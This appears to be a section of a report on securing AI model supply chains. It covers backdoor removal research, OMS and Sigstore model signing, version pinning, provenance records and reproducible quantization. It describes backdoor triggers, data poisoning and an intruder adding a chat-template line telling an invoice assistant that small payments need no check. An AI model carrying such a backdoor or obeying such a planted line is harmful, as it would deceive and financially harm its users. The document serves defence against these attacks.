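*LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why backdoors are difficult to cut out of language models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to study triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling them did not necessarily stop the behaviour, while disabling certain other features suppressed it. A repair that targets the features that react most strongly to the trigger may therefore miss the ones that produce the harm.

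Further training removes backdoors with mixed success. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data greatly weakened the backdoors, but less so when the attacker had prepared for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity and trains it to behave well anyway, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. A TrojAI method called SEAM trains a classifier on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

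An attacker can also block this kind of repair completely. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably become suspicious, because the model would stay the same. The researchers also suggest a defence that does not require detecting the backdoor, which is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. The noise must be larger than the change the attacker makes to the input, but too much noise makes the model's normal answers worse.

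Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem and that a repaired model may keep part of it. They favour repair because large models are expensive to discard. That reasoning applies to a company that has spent months training a model, but the wholesaler downloaded the invoice assistant's model for free and would do better to replace it with one from another publisher. A company that repairs its model should test it with both the recovered trigger and variations of it, since other words may still activate the backdoor.

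## Signing models and recording where they came from

If the wholesaler replaces a suspect model, a digital signature can show that the new files come from the publisher named on the page. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that develops security tools, introduced a common way to sign models. Version 1.0 of its software came out on April 4 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format, OMS, as a standard that any hub or company can use.

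### How OMS works

Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing one character of a file produces a completely different one.
2. The software lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
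4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose the wholesaler keeps a signed model on an office server, and an intruder adds a line to its chat template saying that small payments need no check. The comparison would look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on the server |
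|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 4e1a… | 4e1a… |
| `config.json` | 90c7… | 90c7… |
| `tokenizer.json` | b35d… | b35d… |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 7f02… | d816… |

The last row doesn't match, so verification fails. If the intruder writes the new hash into the manifest, the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest. Signing the new manifest with another key also fails, because the wholesaler's software accepts only the publisher's key. The intruder could still get past verification by deleting the signature or adding an unlisted file, so the software has to reject unsigned models and any files the manifest doesn't list.

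The check catches the change only because the manifest includes the template. Conjunctive poisoning attacks exploit the common practice of signing only the weights, which leaves templates and settings open to change. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use prevents the attack, but open hubs rarely work this way.

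### Signing with a key or a login

A publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, but has to keep that key safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets the publisher use an existing online account instead. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains the process. After the publisher logs in, Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to the account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model and deletes the key. A timestamp or an entry in a public log shows that the publisher signed within those ten minutes.

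To verify the model, the user enters the account name that should have signed it and the service that handled the login. The name has to come from a reliable source, such as the publisher's own website, because a fake model page can list a fake account.

Chainguard found a flaw in Sigstore that let someone with a single stolen login token keep forging signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed it on November 22, 2026, the day they received the report.

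### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To verify a model, a user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs OpenSSF's tool. NVIDIA also recommends checking the tool's hash, in case someone has tampered with the tool.

Meta's Llama 3.1 is one of the signed models in the catalogue. Users check its signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. Users have to trust NVIDIA that those files match Meta's originals.

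Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried signing models automatically during upload, with the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) concludes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor. That is too optimistic, because the uploader of PoisonGPT could have validly signed it as "EleuterAI", and a user who overlooked the missing letter on the page might overlook it in the signature too.

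Hugging Face offers signed commits. Git, the system that stores its repositories, lets anyone enter any name as the author of a change, so the name doesn't prove who made it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* describes how a user can upload a public key and sign changes with the matching private key. The site then marks the commit "Verified", or "Unverified" if it cannot verify the signature. An unsigned commit gets no mark. Signing is optional, so most visitors will probably not notice when the mark is missing.

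The badge is also less useful to a program than to a person reading the page. A user in an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, pointed out that the hub did not publish everyone's public keys, so checking a commit locally could give a different result from the website.

Apparently no one has published a count of models signed with OMS. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and other sites, but did so before OMS existed. For software in general, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion git commits. That figure is weak evidence about models, but it suggests that many people don't sign when signing is optional.

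A signature also helps only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers such as NVIDIA have started signing models, but companies that run the models still have to set up the checks themselves. One tool for Kubernetes verifies a model before the container that uses it starts, but only in parts of the system that an administrator has labelled for checking.

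### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of a known key or account signed them, but not that they were safe when signed. A signed pickle file can still open a reverse shell, and an attacker who trains a backdoored model can sign it. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes, in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication.

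Signing still helps against several of the attacks in earlier sections. An attacker who re-registers an abandoned Hugging Face name, for example, would not have the original owner's signing key. But this protects only users who already know which key to expect.

### Pinning a version

Pinning means requesting a specific commit instead of the latest version, the precaution recommended earlier against re-registered names. A branch name or version tag is less reliable than a commit because the publisher can point it at different files.

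Pinning protects against some changes that a signature check would accept:

| What happens | Signature check | Pinned commit |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters a file on the user's server | Catches it | Misses it, unless the software hashes the stored files again |
| A thief uploads a bad version from the publisher's account | Catches it only if the thief cannot also sign | Keeps the old version |
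| The publisher adds something malicious | Misses it | Keeps the old version |
| The first version was already malicious | Misses it | Misses it |

The Mir2k models are an example of the third row. Mir2k could have signed both the clean and the malicious templates, but users who had pinned their download would have kept the clean one.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains the last row. A stored hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since the user recorded it, but not that they were ever the right ones, so the user has to review a version before pinning it. Pinning also delays the publisher's fixes until the user reviews and approves a newer version. A pin covers only one repository, so if the model's configuration refers to Python code in another repository, that repository needs its own pin.

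*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) includes a simple record of the repository, commit and download date of every model in the experiments, such as `unsloth/Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF`, commit b5044a2, March 2, 2026. The seven-character commit identifier is enough to find the version again, but for security a program should use the full identifier. Seven characters allow only about 268 million combinations, so an attacker could create a different commit that starts with the same seven.

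### Recording how a model was made

Build provenance is a signed record of how someone produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known set of rules for it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says such a record contains the identity of the system that produced the file, that system's instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything it used. For a model, these could be the training service, the version of the training code, and the hashes of the base model and datasets.

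*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an attack on Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 models. In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of the company's Python package. The first releases went through the company's own automated release process and carried valid records of their origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no such records. This difference helped investigators work out what had happened. But a user who accepted only releases with valid records would have rejected the later batch and installed the first one.

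Records of training data have the same weakness. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, the hash in the record will still match the dataset, so checking it won't reveal the poison. The record becomes useful once somebody discovers the poison, because a company can then look up which of its models were trained on that data.

A bill of materials is a broader inventory of what a system contains. CycloneDX and SPDX are the usual formats for software, and both can also describe AI models. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should include. The list includes each model's producer, version, hash and lineage, meaning the models it came from. It also includes each dataset's hash and source, and how the data was collected and labelled.

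Two details weaken the protection the list offers. It allows the model hash to be of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a company could record only the hash of the weights, which would stay the same if someone replaced the chat template. It also lets an author who has no access to the model file enter the hash as unknown. The group considered including an AI system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging how much damage a compromised agent could do, but left it out.

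Signing a bill of materials doesn't make its contents true. Sharif notes in a draft internet standard that the CycloneDX and SPDX formats record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. An attacker can falsely state in a bill of materials that a model descends from Llama, as easily as on a model card.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

A claim about a model's lineage can sometimes be tested against its weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool for this that Cisco released in April 2026. The tool first compares the two models' configurations and treats models with identical architecture specifications as related. If that is inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways. One compares weight values directly, since these have almost no correlation when the models were trained independently.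 Another compares how the vectors for different tokens lie relative to each other, a pattern that survives fine-tuning.

The first stage seems weak as a security check, because an attacker can copy a configuration file and independently trained models can share a design. Still, when Cisco tested the whole tool on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, it judged 107 correctly. It recognised all the ordinary fine-tuned and compressed versions. Cisco attributes the four errors to drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. That can explain relatives the tool missed, but the reported scores imply that one error was a false match between unrelated models.

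Similarity also doesn't establish which of two models came first, a problem that *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses. Nor does it show that a model is clean. PoisonGPT came from GPT-J-6B, so a lineage test should confirm the relationship even though PoisonGPT contains a false fact about the moon landing.

### When a third party compresses the model

Many people run quantized GGUF versions of models, which store the weights with fewer bits. Quantizing changes nearly every byte of the weights, so the original signature no longer applies. Hugging Face (2026) observed that the individuals and small groups who make these versions now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

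The person who made the new file can sign it, but the signature only proves who made it. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. To connect the new file to the original, somebody else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. None of these recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used. Only 19 model cards gave the version of the conversion software. In 148 cases, the source weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the compression) were available, and the main thing missing was a description of the process.

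They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by the same converter. With only the published information, they succeeded with one. Two further details raised this to seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an ARM processor:

- **The precision of each tensor.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard recipe, but the converter had kept some tensors at higher precision.
- **A compiler setting for arithmetic.** Some programs compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. The tiny difference can change which scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

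For the compression types that had differed, turning off the combined operation made the results identical across the tested machines, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model Liu and Tsai checked. The calibration data was harder to reproduce. When they recomputed it from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A converter therefore has to publish the calibration file itself.

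Accepting a near match instead would let an attacker hide tampering. Liu and Tsai found that ordinary differences between machines could mask random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit. They propose that converters sign a manifest of all their inputs so that anyone can repeat the conversion. Even an exact match would not reveal a source model designed to become harmful when someone compresses it honestly.

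With enough memory and disk space, the wholesaler could more simply download the signed original, verify it, compress it on its own machine and sign the result with its own key. This removes the unknown converter, although the wholesaler still has to trust the original publisher and the conversion software.

### Official guidance and the law

The guidance from Australia and its partners, last updated in March 2026, recommends most of these measures together. The agencies advise organisations to check hashes and signatures, ask suppliers for bills of materials, and keep a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which a developer publishes a model's components and instructions so that users can rebuild it and compare the result. Liu and Tsai's trial suggests that this is realistic for a conversion, but few users could afford to repeat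 a large model's training.

No law in force seems to require a publisher to sign a model or a user to check the signature. The G7 group describes its list as voluntary, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties in the EU's AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect. The Act's requirement to guard against model poisoning is not yet in force. The Australian guidance suggests writing security requirements into contracts with suppliers, but someone who downloads a free model from a stranger usually has no contract.
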